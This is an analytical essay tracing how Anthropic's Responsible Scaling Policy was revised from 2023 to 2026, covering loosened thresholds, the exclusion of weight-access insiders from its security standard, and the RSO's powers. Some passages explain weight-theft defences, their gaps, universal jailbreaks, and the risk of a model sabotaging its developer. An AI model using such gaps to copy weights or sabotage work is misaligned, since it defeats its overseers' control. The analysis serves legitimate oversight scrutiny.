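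Anthropic published much of the missing detail separately, on its policy updates page. It described plans to use fake model weights as bait, search regularly for listening devices and set up four layers of protection against misuse. Outsiders can see what the company intends to do, but Anthropic called the plans non-binding and could drop any of them without amending the policy.

The changelog describes the new list of attackers as a clarification, but the list also narrows the requirement. The old standard required theft to be expensive for every state. The new one covers state programmes only when they use broad, untargeted methods, and leaves out those that specifically target Anthropic. The company argued that further tests should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully help such states do harm, which is a reasonable basis for lowering the standard.

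At ASL-2, Anthropic dropped monitoring for scaled attacks, including distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers. It reasoned that if a model can't help cause a catastrophe, a copy of it shouldn't be able to either, however much the copying hurts the company's business. This is fairly persuasive within the policy's logic.

### When a competitor goes first

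In footnote 18 of version 2.0, Anthropic says it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own model would then add relatively little danger. If Anthropic lowers its safeguards, it must acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

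The emergency clause in version 1.0 was much narrower than the 2024 footnote. It was meant for cases like a reckless rogue state, and only where AI could help stop the catastrophe. The footnote can apply to an ordinary commercial rival, even if Anthropic's model wouldn't help against the danger. Under the footnote, Anthropic has to make a case to the government but no longer has to consult it before acting.

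In a footnote, Anthropic also said it might lower its safeguards because of other companies' dangerous models, a justification it had ruled out in 2023 as a race to the bottom. The footnote is attached to the rule on policy changes, so the Board would presumably still have to approve the lower safeguards. The Board could always have approved such an amendment, but Anthropic had now announced a justification for it in advance. The changelog does not mention the footnote.

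In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the policy had "always" included language about revising key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is true from version 2.0 onwards, but it is hard to support for version 1.0, because the emergency clause was about imminent catastrophe and the footnote on other companies' models suggested the opposite. By version 3.1, Anthropic had put its commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix.

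Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the 2024 footnote was fine but the test was wrong for one important case, a company trying to win the race to keep a more reckless rival from winning. Such a company might add a great deal of risk itself and still reduce the total, whereas a company that stays behind the leaders may add little risk by matching their safeguards. Stein-Perlman also wanted Anthropic to be much blunter if it ever used the footnote, for example by stating how many deaths a year it expected to cause.

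### Four lapses and their remedies

When it published the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had not followed the letter of version 1.0. It judged all of them to pose minimal risk.

- Staff finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. With the new six-month interval, this would have been comfortably on time.
- They replaced the sample tasks for autonomy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring. Version 2.0 has no fixed tests, so staff can now do this freely.
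- In one area, they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. That is also permissible now, because the buffer is gone.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. This could still be a breach, since testers must match realistic attackers, and Anthropic said it had begun to track such gaps.

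The new text therefore permits three of the four. This is roughly what the correction explanation predicts, though it also looks bad. The size of the change is more informative. Anthropic had missed a deadline by three days, and it responded by adding about three months. A short grace period, or a rule that tests must start within three months, would have been enough to fix the scheduling problem. The longer interval makes sense only if three months was generally too short for good work, as Anthropic claimed.

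Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the lapses, since outsiders could hardly have discovered all of them. But it also said the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, and Stein-Perlman rightly objected that the company had said the opposite in its report on Claude 3. An employee who had worked on the rewrite described the situation more accurately in the comments, saying that testers had underestimated the models significantly, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to show that they had crossed them. Stein-Perlman accepted that conclusion.

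### Could outsiders check the new standards?

Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, objected mainly to their vagueness. One objection was that Version 2.0 fails the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses fears of AI catastrophe. A policy passes if another company could adopt it, put someone with LeCun's views in charge of it, and still be safe. Stein-Perlman's reason was that Version 2.0 consists largely of promises to make a good case, and the chief executive and the RSO decide whether the case is good.

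A company whose policy passes the LeCun test could lose all its safety leaders and the rules would still protect the public, as long as nobody amended them. If the policy fails the test, a new RSO with lower standards could weaken the company's safeguards without amending it. The October 2024 changes therefore made Anthropic more dependent on the people in these posts, whether or not any departure led to the rewrite.

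The employee and Stein-Perlman even argued over the word "routinely". The employee thought the policy already required a full assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman replied that if staff checked every two months, they might find after five and a half months that no assessment was due, and not look again until seven and a half. Stein-Perlman didn't expect Anthropic to exploit this, but wanted to be able to say clearly what the company had promised.

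Other replies showed that the old numerical thresholds were harder to measure precisely than they looked. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of misdescribing its replication threshold, but withdrew the charge after another commenter went through the 2023 text. The threshold was passing half of a broad class of tasks, and the five published tasks were only a sample. A model that can pass exactly half of that class has an even chance of passing two or fewer of five tasks, and so of appearing to be below the threshold.

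Stein-Perlman also changed position on security, having first objected in the comments that Anthropic had replaced specific controls with vague themes and had never published the fuller list of ASL-3 measures it had promised to release after a RAND report, which came out in May. A commenter replied that the new text was clearer about the most important matters, namely which attackers the company must stop and how it should check its defences. Stein-Perlman then agreed that committing to particular controls in advance would waste resources, because nobody yet knew which would work best, but added that strong commitments of a more general kind require outside audits.

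The most important disagreement in the thread was over whether such audits were possible. One commenter, writing on Anthropic's behalf, knew of no third party able to carry them out. Stein-Perlman replied that METR had wanted to try, but companies had not given it enough access. A commenter from METR confirmed that it was short of capacity, but said the bigger obstacle was companies' reluctance to share access and information. METR could, for example, have reviewed a testing plan or placed an observer inside the company without running a full evaluation. That undermines the claim that Anthropic had no real alternative to judging itself.

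### Outside ratings

Two weeks before the rewrite, the TIME article *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported the first ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, with a "moderate" 2.2 points out of 5. In SaferAI's next ratings, in July 2025, Anthropic scored highest again, but with a "weak" 35 percent. If the scales are comparable, its score fell from 44 percent (2.2 out of 5).

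The rewrite may well have caused part of this drop. Soon after its release, a SaferAI employee called the new text weaker and vaguer. But Anthropic had revised the policy twice more by July 2025, so the scores can't isolate the effect of one revision, even though Semafor described the second study, which used 65 criteria, as the same analysis. Stein-Perlman went through the employee's claim point by point and agreed that the autonomy threshold and the rules for releasing ASL-3 models were weaker. But Stein-Perlman thought that the biological weapons threshold and ASL-3 security were not really weaker, and that the old text had been fairly vague too.

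In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* graded Anthropic's safety framework D+, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's D-, and those of three other companies F. Anthropic had loosened its policy, but it was still the best of the six by the index's standard, which none of the companies came close to meeting.

A later SaferAI study of twelve companies, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. It also gave Anthropic 75 percent for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. The 2024 rewrite had given that officer more discretion and more duties.

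### Was it a net loosening?

Twelve of the seventeen changes in the table loosen the policy, but this count is nearly meaningless. Internal critique, outside experts and the compliance review share one row, and giving each its own row would make the rewrite look stricter. The count also gives equal weight to dropping the distillation rule and changing who decides whether a model is dangerous, though the second matters far more.

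A reader who mainly wants outsiders to be able to catch Anthropic breaking a promise should see the rewrite as a large loosening. The missing numbers were imperfect, but anyone could have used them to question the company's conduct, as the three-day delay shows. A reader who cares more about the quality of Anthropic's internal decisions could reasonably see an improvement, because the rewrite added better tests, written arguments, more criticism and a burden of proof that favours caution.

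The rewrite was a moderate net loosening. Most of the tightenings concern how Anthropic documents and reviews its decisions, while several of the loosenings affect when it must stop or add protection. The main exception is the new burden of proof, a tightening that does affect those requirements. It would make the rewrite a net tightening only if the chief executive and the RSO could be expected to apply it strictly even when a delay would be expensive, and nothing in the text guarantees that.

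Much of the rewrite can be explained as correcting mistakes, since Anthropic could point to real faults in the test schedule, the buffer and the fixed tests. This is a weaker explanation for the competitor footnote and the change to the promise to keep the company's finances ready for a pause. Anthropic identified no fault in the old text on either point, and both changes make it easier to carry on when stopping would cost money.

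## The two 2025 revisions before the release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic revised its policy on 31 March 2025 and again on 14 May. Both revisions were short, and Anthropic called both minor on its website. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 protections. In each revision, it had loosened one of the ASL-3 rules, which had existed since 2023 but had not yet applied to a product.

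### New thresholds in version 2.1

Version 2.1 has two thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the older one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic science education make or obtain such a weapon. Anthropic assumes that these people have money and up to a year, but no special expertise. It compares what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. If it used the previous model as the baseline instead, each new model might look harmless because it was only slightly more capable.

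The new threshold, CBRN-4, concerns state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A model reaches this threshold if a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could use the model to nearly match the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

Anthropic also split the threshold for automated AI research into one for AI that can replace a junior researcher and one for AI that can dramatically speed up AI progress, each with its own requirements.

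| Threshold | What the model can do | Security against theft | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training | ASL-3 | ASL-3 protections against misuse |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help moderately resourced state programmes | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 protections against misuse expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher | ASL-3 | A written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptably low |
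| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 | A similar written case expected |

The numbering is confusing because AI R&D-4 calls for ASL-3 security. If a model already has ASL-3 protections because of its knowledge of weapons, gaining the ability to replace junior researchers triggers only the written case and no further security.

Splitting the AI R&D threshold in two mostly tightened the policy. Anthropic had expected in 2024 that a written case would be needed, and the revision required one for AI R&D-4. The minimum level of security for AI R&D-5 rose from ASL-3 to ASL-4. The policy loosened in one respect, because Anthropic no longer expected to protect a model that could do a junior researcher's work against theft by states, though it had never firmly promised to.

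### The promise to define the next level first

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and its tests before training an ASL-3 model. This ensured that the company would know how to recognize the next level of danger before it built a model that might pose it. Without such a promise, a developer could train well past ASL-3 and have no test to show that it had gone too far.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1. It said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards.

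The table above supports the premise. A model that can help amateurs build weapons needs ASL-3 protection against both theft and misuse, while one that can replace a junior researcher needs ASL-3 protection only against theft. A company that has promised to define "the ASL-4 tests" must first decide which abilities belong to ASL-4, and that decision is partly arbitrary.

But Anthropic could have solved this problem without dropping the promise. It could have made the promise separately for each danger, which would have required no levels. For instance, it could have committed to define tests for CBRN-4 before training any model past CBRN-3.

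The replacement also takes effect later. Under version 2.1, Anthropic adds any missing thresholds "in parallel with" upgrading its safeguards, and by then the model that made the upgrade necessary probably exists. The company must still describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or releasing a model that reaches it. That helps only if staff can tell in advance that a model will reach the threshold, which was the purpose of the warning tests.

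The change was therefore a loosening, though it mattered less in practice than the wording suggests. Anthropic had just written down thresholds above CBRN-3, and before releasing Claude Opus 4 it concluded that the model didn't need ASL-4 protections. It could hardly have reached that conclusion without some kind of testing, but the policy no longer required it to have such tests ready before training.

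### How openly Anthropic disclosed the change

Anthropic's web server holds two copies of version 2.1 with identical changelogs, in which the company writes that it has "decided not to maintain" the commitment and explains why. The copies differ only trivially. One has some wrong page numbers in its contents and a stray link to a Google document after the table of thresholds, and the other omits the changelog from its contents. Both give only the policy's effective date, so the match can't prove that the admission was there from the first day, only that it wasn't added between one copy and the other.

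Anthropic is less candid in the version history on its website. The entry for 31 March describes the new weapons threshold, the split and the "general commitment to reevaluate" the thresholds, but leaves out the stronger promise that this commitment replaced. Someone who read only the web page would have thought that Anthropic had added a commitment, when it had weakened one. The page also links to a redline (a copy with the changes marked) for version 2.2 but not for 2.1.

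On the day Claude Opus 4 came out, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely brought the dropped promise to wider attention in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Lovely charged that the company had released a model it was treating as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite, which had changed the meaning of the levels. But Anthropic's list of changes for October 2024 doesn't mention the promise, and its March 2025 entry implies that the promise had lasted until then.

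After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article with this response and a correction noting that the version history didn't flag the dropped promise, but a redline linked from the same page did discuss it. This was presumably the redline for version 2.2, which would have reproduced the March changelog. Lovely maintained that the 2023 promise had also covered warning tests, and that the current policy contained none for ASL-4.

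Lovely's first claim was too strong, because CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 are the kind of thresholds that call for ASL-4. But ASL-4 was still largely undefined in Anthropic's own terminology, because "ASL" now referred only to safeguards and the company had said almost nothing about those at ASL-4. It had said that the security part would protect against theft by states, and it had left the details for CBRN-4 to "a future update".

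The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the formal procedure for amending the policy. Lovely answered that Anthropic had designed this procedure itself, and wanted the company to clearly flag any change important enough to need the Trust's approval. No change needs the Trust's approval, because Anthropic only has to consult the Trust. Anthropic could more simply list every dropped commitment on the web page, which in this case would have taken one sentence.

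So "quietly" is an accurate description of the web page but not of the policy document. Anthropic explained what it had dropped and why in the changelog on page 18, which is more than a company trying to hide the change would have done. But far fewer people read a changelog than a summary, and Anthropic's summary mentioned only the favorable part of the revision.

Anthropic dropped its promise 52 days before it released Claude Opus 4, so the promise no longer applied at the release. In the comments under a copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader wondered whether the company had technically kept it, because it hadn't decided that the model had definitely reached ASL-3. In the same comments, Lovely called the 14 May revision a "more significant walkback".

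### Which employees the security standard covers

The 14 May revision changed the footnote attached to "internal employees" in the ASL-3 Security Standard's list of attackers. In version 2.1, the footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly staff working for or coerced by a capable foreign government. The version 2.2 footnote excluded far more people.

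| Possible thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee without access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access, or can request it | Covered | Not covered |
| Employee working for a state | Covered unless highly sophisticated | Not covered |

Anthropic calls the employees in the first row "basic" insiders and those in the second "sophisticated" insiders. The labels depend on access to the relevant machines rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the accounts department is a basic insider. The definitions overlap because a basic insider is someone who doesn't have access, while sophisticated insiders include people who can request it. An employee who could request access but never has fits both definitions.

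A computer has to load a model's weights to run the model, so someone who can give that computer arbitrary commands may be able to copy the weights. An employee without this access has to break in first, much as an outsider would. Version 2.2 therefore dropped the protection against the employees who could steal the weights most easily, while keeping it against employees without this access.

It is unclear how many people this covers. Anthropic mentioned a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", but published no figure and didn't define what counts as a system that processes weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suspected that the phrase covered everyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff.

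Greenblatt also doubted that a company could protect itself well against organised criminals, who remained on the list, without protecting itself against its own staff. Criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, and they can then do whatever that employee could do.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a partial answer to this, called two-party control. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. A criminal with one stolen account would still need the second person's approval, and the same control should also stop an employee acting alone. It evidently didn't work everywhere, since the company's plans for improvement included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. If it had, Anthropic would have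 had much less need to exclude these employees from the standard.

The exclusion may also have weakened internal resistance without anyone leaving, by making it harder for staff to object to poor security. Greenblatt pointed out that employees can judge their company's defences fairly easily by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. If an engineer found an easy way to do it, the company was probably in breach of version 2.1, but under version 2.2 it had decided to accept that risk.

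### Does theft by an insider matter?

Anthropic argued that the dangers behind the ASL-3 Security Standard didn't justify protection against these insiders. For CBRN-3, it mainly worried that many people would get an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats all of a model's protections. Anthropic also thought the few employees who might steal the weights would hardly change the total risk. For AI R&D-4, it worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

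The argument about weapons has some merit, because anyone with an internet connection can try to jailbreak Claude, while only employees can attempt an inside theft. But a theft is harder to undo. Anthropic expected to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks. It could do nothing about a stolen copy, which a thief could run for years and pass on to others. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic wrote that stolen weights would give attackers the persistent, unrestricted access that was central to its fears about weapons.

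Anthropic still required protection against criminals and terrorists stealing the weights, which it would have had little reason to do if theft hardly mattered for amateur weapons. A stolen copy does the same harm whoever takes it. The case for excluding insiders from this requirement must therefore depend on how unlikely they are to steal anything, which depends on how many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee with access has a 0.05 percent chance per year of stealing the weights, independently of the others. With 20 such employees, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9995²⁰, or about 1 percent. With 200, it is about 10 percent. Anthropic may well be right that the number is small enough, but it gave outsiders no way to check.

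Greenblatt found the reasoning about automated research least convincing. A model that can replace junior researchers would be valuable to any AI developer, including a hostile or reckless one, and whoever stole it could use it to build more dangerous systems faster. ASL-3 security also has to suffice for every model between the current threshold and the next. Greenblatt thought Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until AI was making AI research about five times faster. By then, states would have very strong reasons to steal the weights.

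Anthropic's reply addresses only sabotage, so it leaves this objection unanswered. An AI system that sabotages its developer is dangerous even if no one steals it, but theft can still cause harm.

Greenblatt was much less worried about Claude Opus 4 itself, and didn't consider a temporary security shortfall for this one model a very big deal. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security mattered less for weapons made by amateurs, and thought that other companies had made worse security commitments. Greenblatt guessed that AI models of that time, with no protections, would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, which is a large number but far short of the extinction that most concerns many AI safety researchers.

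### What Anthropic activated on 22 May

The revision took effect eight days before the standard first applied to a model.

- February 2025: Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. It then decided to give its next leading model ASL-3 protections even if it hadn't yet found them necessary.
- 31 March: it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance.
- 14 May: it excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard.
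- 22 May: it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that ASL-3 protections were in place.

Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it said it behaved unlike any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

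To prevent misuse, Anthropic added separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless exchanges. Slower systems check conversations afterwards for anything the filters missed, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks. Organisations with a legitimate need for blocked information can apply for an exemption.

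Anthropic installed more than 100 new security controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief who could send out only one megabyte per second unnoticed would need about 11 and a half days to steal a terabyte of weights. Anthropic called its version of this control preliminary. It reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security and related areas. That was just inside the range it had expected the standard to require, but lower than the share it had reported a year earlier, if both figures count the same jobs.

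These protections cost money, added computation to every conversation and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic met most of a demanding standard, after removing what was probably one of the hardest parts to meet.

### Had Anthropic been breaking its own rule?

Greenblatt's main objection was that a company shouldn't lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. This led to a more serious suspicion that Anthropic had been breaking its policy until 14 May. That would be the case if the security it had ready in early May met the new standard but not the old one, which would explain why it changed the footnote, and if it had already concluded that Claude Opus 4 might need ASL-3.

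Greenblatt listed several innocent explanations. The policy allows temporary measures that give the same level of protection, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic might have used one that was too inconvenient to keep up for long. A late security review might also have found a weakness, which staff then covered with temporary measures until the rule changed. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design of the ASL-3 controls, so a late discovery is believable.

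Anthropic may also have reached its formal conclusion about the model only after 14 May. That would have complied with the policy, but it would mean that the company decided in the eight days before release and changed the rule while the decision was pending. Greenblatt thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the easier rule was in place.

The changelog and the ASL-3 report do not show which of these happened, and there is no direct evidence of a breach. Anthropic published the dates of its revisions but not when it concluded that the model might need ASL-3, so outsiders cannot verify that it complied.

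### Was ASL-3 only a precaution?

Anthropic could reply that its policy didn't require the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. When it announced them, the company wrote that it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. It said it was erring on the side of caution, which the policy allows, and might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. If the protections were voluntary, Anthropic gained nothing by making the ASL-3 standard easier to meet, and the timing of the revision would look much less suspicious.

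The reply confuses whether the model could really help an amateur build a weapon with whether the policy required ASL-3 protections. Anthropic didn't know if the model could help, but the policy almost certainly required the protections anyway, because the October 2024 rewrite had put the burden of proof on the company. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic said it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Even when it announced the step as a precaution, Anthropic explained that the policy requires stronger protections when the company hasn't yet determined that a model is far enough below a threshold.

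Version 2.2 allows Anthropic to release a model, or even store it, only if the model is far enough below every threshold or the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. On 22 May, Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below every threshold, so it needed the safeguards. It needed them even if, as a defender might argue, it was still testing and so hadn't formally failed to show that the model was safe under ASL-2. It could have avoided ASL-3 only by delaying the release until it had finished testing and found the model safe enough.

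Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without ASL-3 protections. It had concluded that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold, although Greenblatt doubted that anyone could be so sure. If the company had been adding the protections simply out of caution, it could have added them to both models, but it added them only to Opus 4, which it lacked the evidence to release without them.

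After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to prepare the protections before it knew whether it would need them. That was a precaution, and the company deserves credit for planning ahead. By the time it released Claude Opus 4, however, the protections were required.

### Rules that loosen as they start to apply

The timing looks bad for Anthropic. The company narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before the standard first applied to any of its models. The promise about ASL-4 would have constrained the company at about the same time. But most of the stricter rules in version 2.1 concerned abilities that no model was expected to have for some time. A company under commercial pressure would behave like this, because strict rules about distant abilities barely restrict its current work.

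Looking back in 2026, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had changed requirements "when inconvenient". He thought openly abandoning a commitment was more honest than silently changing the policy just before a release. Lovely quoted a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who had predicted in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI approached human level, when competition would override them.

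One of the tightenings mattered fairly soon, so Anthropic had not been strict only about rules that would never burden it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its best models had reached AI R&D-4, and that its judgements were more subjective than it would like. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. The report was much like the written case that version 2.1 would have required if the model had been above the threshold.

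The timing also fits the correction explanation, since staff were installing a hundred new controls and may have found some requirements impractical. Full protection against insiders can be very burdensome. For example, Greenblatt described requiring a second, randomly chosen employee to inspect every command before anyone can do anything unusual with the weights.

But Anthropic argued that the protection was unnecessary, given how it expected the harm to occur, rather than that the old rule was impractical. It could have made that argument in October 2024, when it wrote the list of attackers, and nothing it said in May suggested that the dangers had changed in those seven months. Staff may have analysed the threat properly only when they had to build the defences. That is plausible, but Anthropic explained only its conclusion, and it should also explain what it learned if it wants outsiders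 to believe it.

Anthropic also put nothing in place of what it removed. It could, for example, have required two-party control for everyone with access to the weights with little extra effort, since it already had such a control. It only promised to keep improving its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels, without setting a date or a minimum. Pressure is therefore the better explanation for the insider exclusion, though not by a wide margin. The two explanations are closer for the ASL-4 promise, because Anthropic identified a real fault and offered a partial replacement.

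The two revisions shouldn't count as separate tests of either explanation, because they came 44 days apart, before the same release and under the same commercial conditions. They still fit the departure explanation poorly. Under the procedure that Anthropic's spokesperson cited to Lovely, both began as formal proposals from the chief executive and the RSO, the two people with the best opportunity to block the loosening.

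## The new Responsible Scaling Officer and the researchers who came from OpenAI

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, was the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time of both 2025 revisions. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another founder, on the day of the October 2024 rewrite. Anthropic also hired several prominent researchers in 2024 who had worked at OpenAI, including Jan Leike. If safety policies weaken because their defenders leave, hiring more defenders should make a policy harder to weaken. But the new researchers had much less say over the text than the founders did, so their arrival is only a weak test of this idea.

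### How the RSO's job grew

In version 1.0, Anthropic made the RSO responsible for seeing that the company carried out its commitments. The RSO had to report progress and any shortcomings to the Board and the Trust every quarter. The policy didn't say who would do several related tasks, such as checking Anthropic's contracts with distribution partners. If a model passed the next danger level during training, the chief executive and the head of information security had to meet urgently with others, but that provision didn't mention the RSO.

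Anthropic gave the RSO seven duties in version 2.0. Most of them survive in version 3.4, the policy that Anthropic adopted in July 2026.

| Matter | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the post | Proper execution of the commitments | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through an effective policy | Implementing the policy |
| Changes to the policy | No stated role | Proposes them | Proposes them |
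| Training and deployment | No stated role | Approves relevant decisions | Approves relevant decisions |
| Major contracts | No stated role | Reviews them | Reviews them |
| Putting the policy into practice | Ensures it and reports quarterly | Oversees it, including resources | Oversees it, including resources |
| Reports of breaches | No stated role | Receives and addresses them | Receives and addresses them, but staff can choose another recipient |
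| Telling the Board about serious breaches | Reports substantial failures | Reports breaches that pose material risk | The company reports them |
| Unclear wording | No stated role | Decides what it means | Decides what it means |

The power to interpret unclear wording may be more important than it looks. Under version 2.0, if a passage was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive and try to clarify the text in the next update. The company could act on that interpretation for months before the Board approved any new wording. For example, Anthropic never defined the "systems that process model weights" in its insider exclusion of May 2025, so whoever interprets the phrase helps decide how many employees the security standard has to guard against.

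Some of the RSO's powers could only make the company more careful. The RSO could order a full round of tests at any time. If a model was just below a threshold, the RSO could also limit growth in effective compute to less than the usual fourfold until the ASL-3 measures were ready. Other powers could make the company more or less careful, such as the power the RSO shared with the chief executive to approve interim measures in place of the normal ASL-3 safeguards.

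Since a release needed a decision from both executives, the RSO should have been able to stop it by refusing. But the text didn't cover what would happen if the staff thought their own case was weak and the two executives found it good enough.

The RSO's duty to oversee resources could have addressed a complaint like Leike's about OpenAI, where his team had struggled to get computing power. But Anthropic never said how the RSO should ensure resources were sufficient, or whether the RSO could take computing power from another team.

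By version 3.4, the post's purpose had narrowed from reducing catastrophic risk to implementing the policy. The earlier purpose gave the officer a reason to resist a weaker policy, but an officer can implement a weaker policy and still do the new job well. The RSO still proposes changes, so the new wording may make little practical difference, though it gives the officer less to cite in an argument with the chief executive.

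Anthropic also changed who hears complaints. It had set up an anonymous channel by May 2024, earlier than version 1.0 required, and reports went to the RSO by default. After the rewrite, the same person approved releases and received complaints that a release had broken the rules. Version 2.0 let staff go to the Board only if the complaint concerned the RSO's own conduct. According to the policy's web page, Anthropic introduced a new reporting policy in February 2026 with more channels and a way to make informal inquiries. Staff can now also take complaints to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. This clearly tightens the policy and addresses a problem that the 2024 expansion of the RSO's job had made worse.

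### A change of role

Anthropic announced the handover from McCandlish to Kaplan, then chief science officer, together with version 2.0. McCandlish had overseen the policy's first year and would continue to focus on his work as chief technology officer. The company gave no further reason for the change.

McCandlish stayed at the company and could still object to changes, so this was a change of role rather than a leadership exit. The RSO had no formal power to block proposals until version 2.0 took effect and Kaplan took over, so McCandlish did not give up that power. NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*, an unofficial profile from mid-2026, lists him as Anthropic's chief architect, working on large-scale training after a leadership restructuring in October 2025. By then, Anthropic had hired Rahul Patil from Stripe as its chief technology officer.

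McCandlish has since gained some indirect power over the policy. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic planned to give a company owned by its seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. As founders, McCandlish and Kaplan therefore share in choosing some of the people who approve changes to the policy, whichever of them is RSO.

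The handover might still have mattered. Suppose McCandlish had refused to support the rewrite, and the chief executive had replaced him with someone who would. That would essentially be the departure explanation, since moving an objector to another post can remove resistance just as an exit does, but a count of exits would not include it.

There is no evidence that this happened. Anthropic announced the rewrite and the change of RSO on the same day, so McCandlish was presumably still RSO during much of the drafting. Version 1.0 didn't specify who had to propose amendments, and Anthropic hasn't published who proposed this one. McCandlish may have supported it, opposed it or left it to others. The two 2025 revisions are easier to interpret, because by March Kaplan had been RSO for more than five months and the formal procedure required a proposal from him.

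### Advancing and restraining the models

Kaplan's two jobs can conflict. As chief science officer, he is supposed to help the company build more capable models, but as RSO he may have to stop it from training or selling them.

His research background makes him unusually well qualified for the second job. Kaplan joined OpenAI in 2019 and was an author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, according to NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan*. He and his colleagues found that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. If the other resources kept pace, their measure of a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the −0.05, so ten times as much computing power reduced the error by about 11 percent (1 − 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵).

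Anthropic's safety policy relies on patterns like this. The 2023 version measured effective compute by tracking how models' abilities grow with scale, for instance through their prediction error on a set of test data. Someone who helped discover the pattern should be good at judging whether a new model has grown enough to need another round of tests. The discovery also gave AI companies a strong reason to build larger models, because they could expect greater spending to produce better ones.

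Other industries try to separate such jobs. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, advises that a bank's chief risk officer should in principle hold no other senior management post. When tests give mixed results, even an honest executive may find the reassuring ones more convincing if their research programme depends on the answer. SaferAI had credited Anthropic with having a dedicated executive risk officer, but the first two people in the role both had other jobs as well.

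A separate officer would have problems too. A compliance specialist without technical authority might learn about a training run late, or fail to see why a test was misleading. A founder is hard to fire, and researchers are likely to listen when the chief scientist tells them to stop. But a founder usually has a large financial stake in the company's success, even if they are independent of the chief executive. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that the company was valued at $60 billion in a January 2025 funding round.

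McCandlish, Kaplan's predecessor as RSO, had the same kind of conflict, because his job as chief technology officer also depended on building better models. But in his year as RSO, the policy mainly required him to check and report on what the company was doing. Kaplan's role included the power to approve training and releases, so the conflict affected more important decisions.

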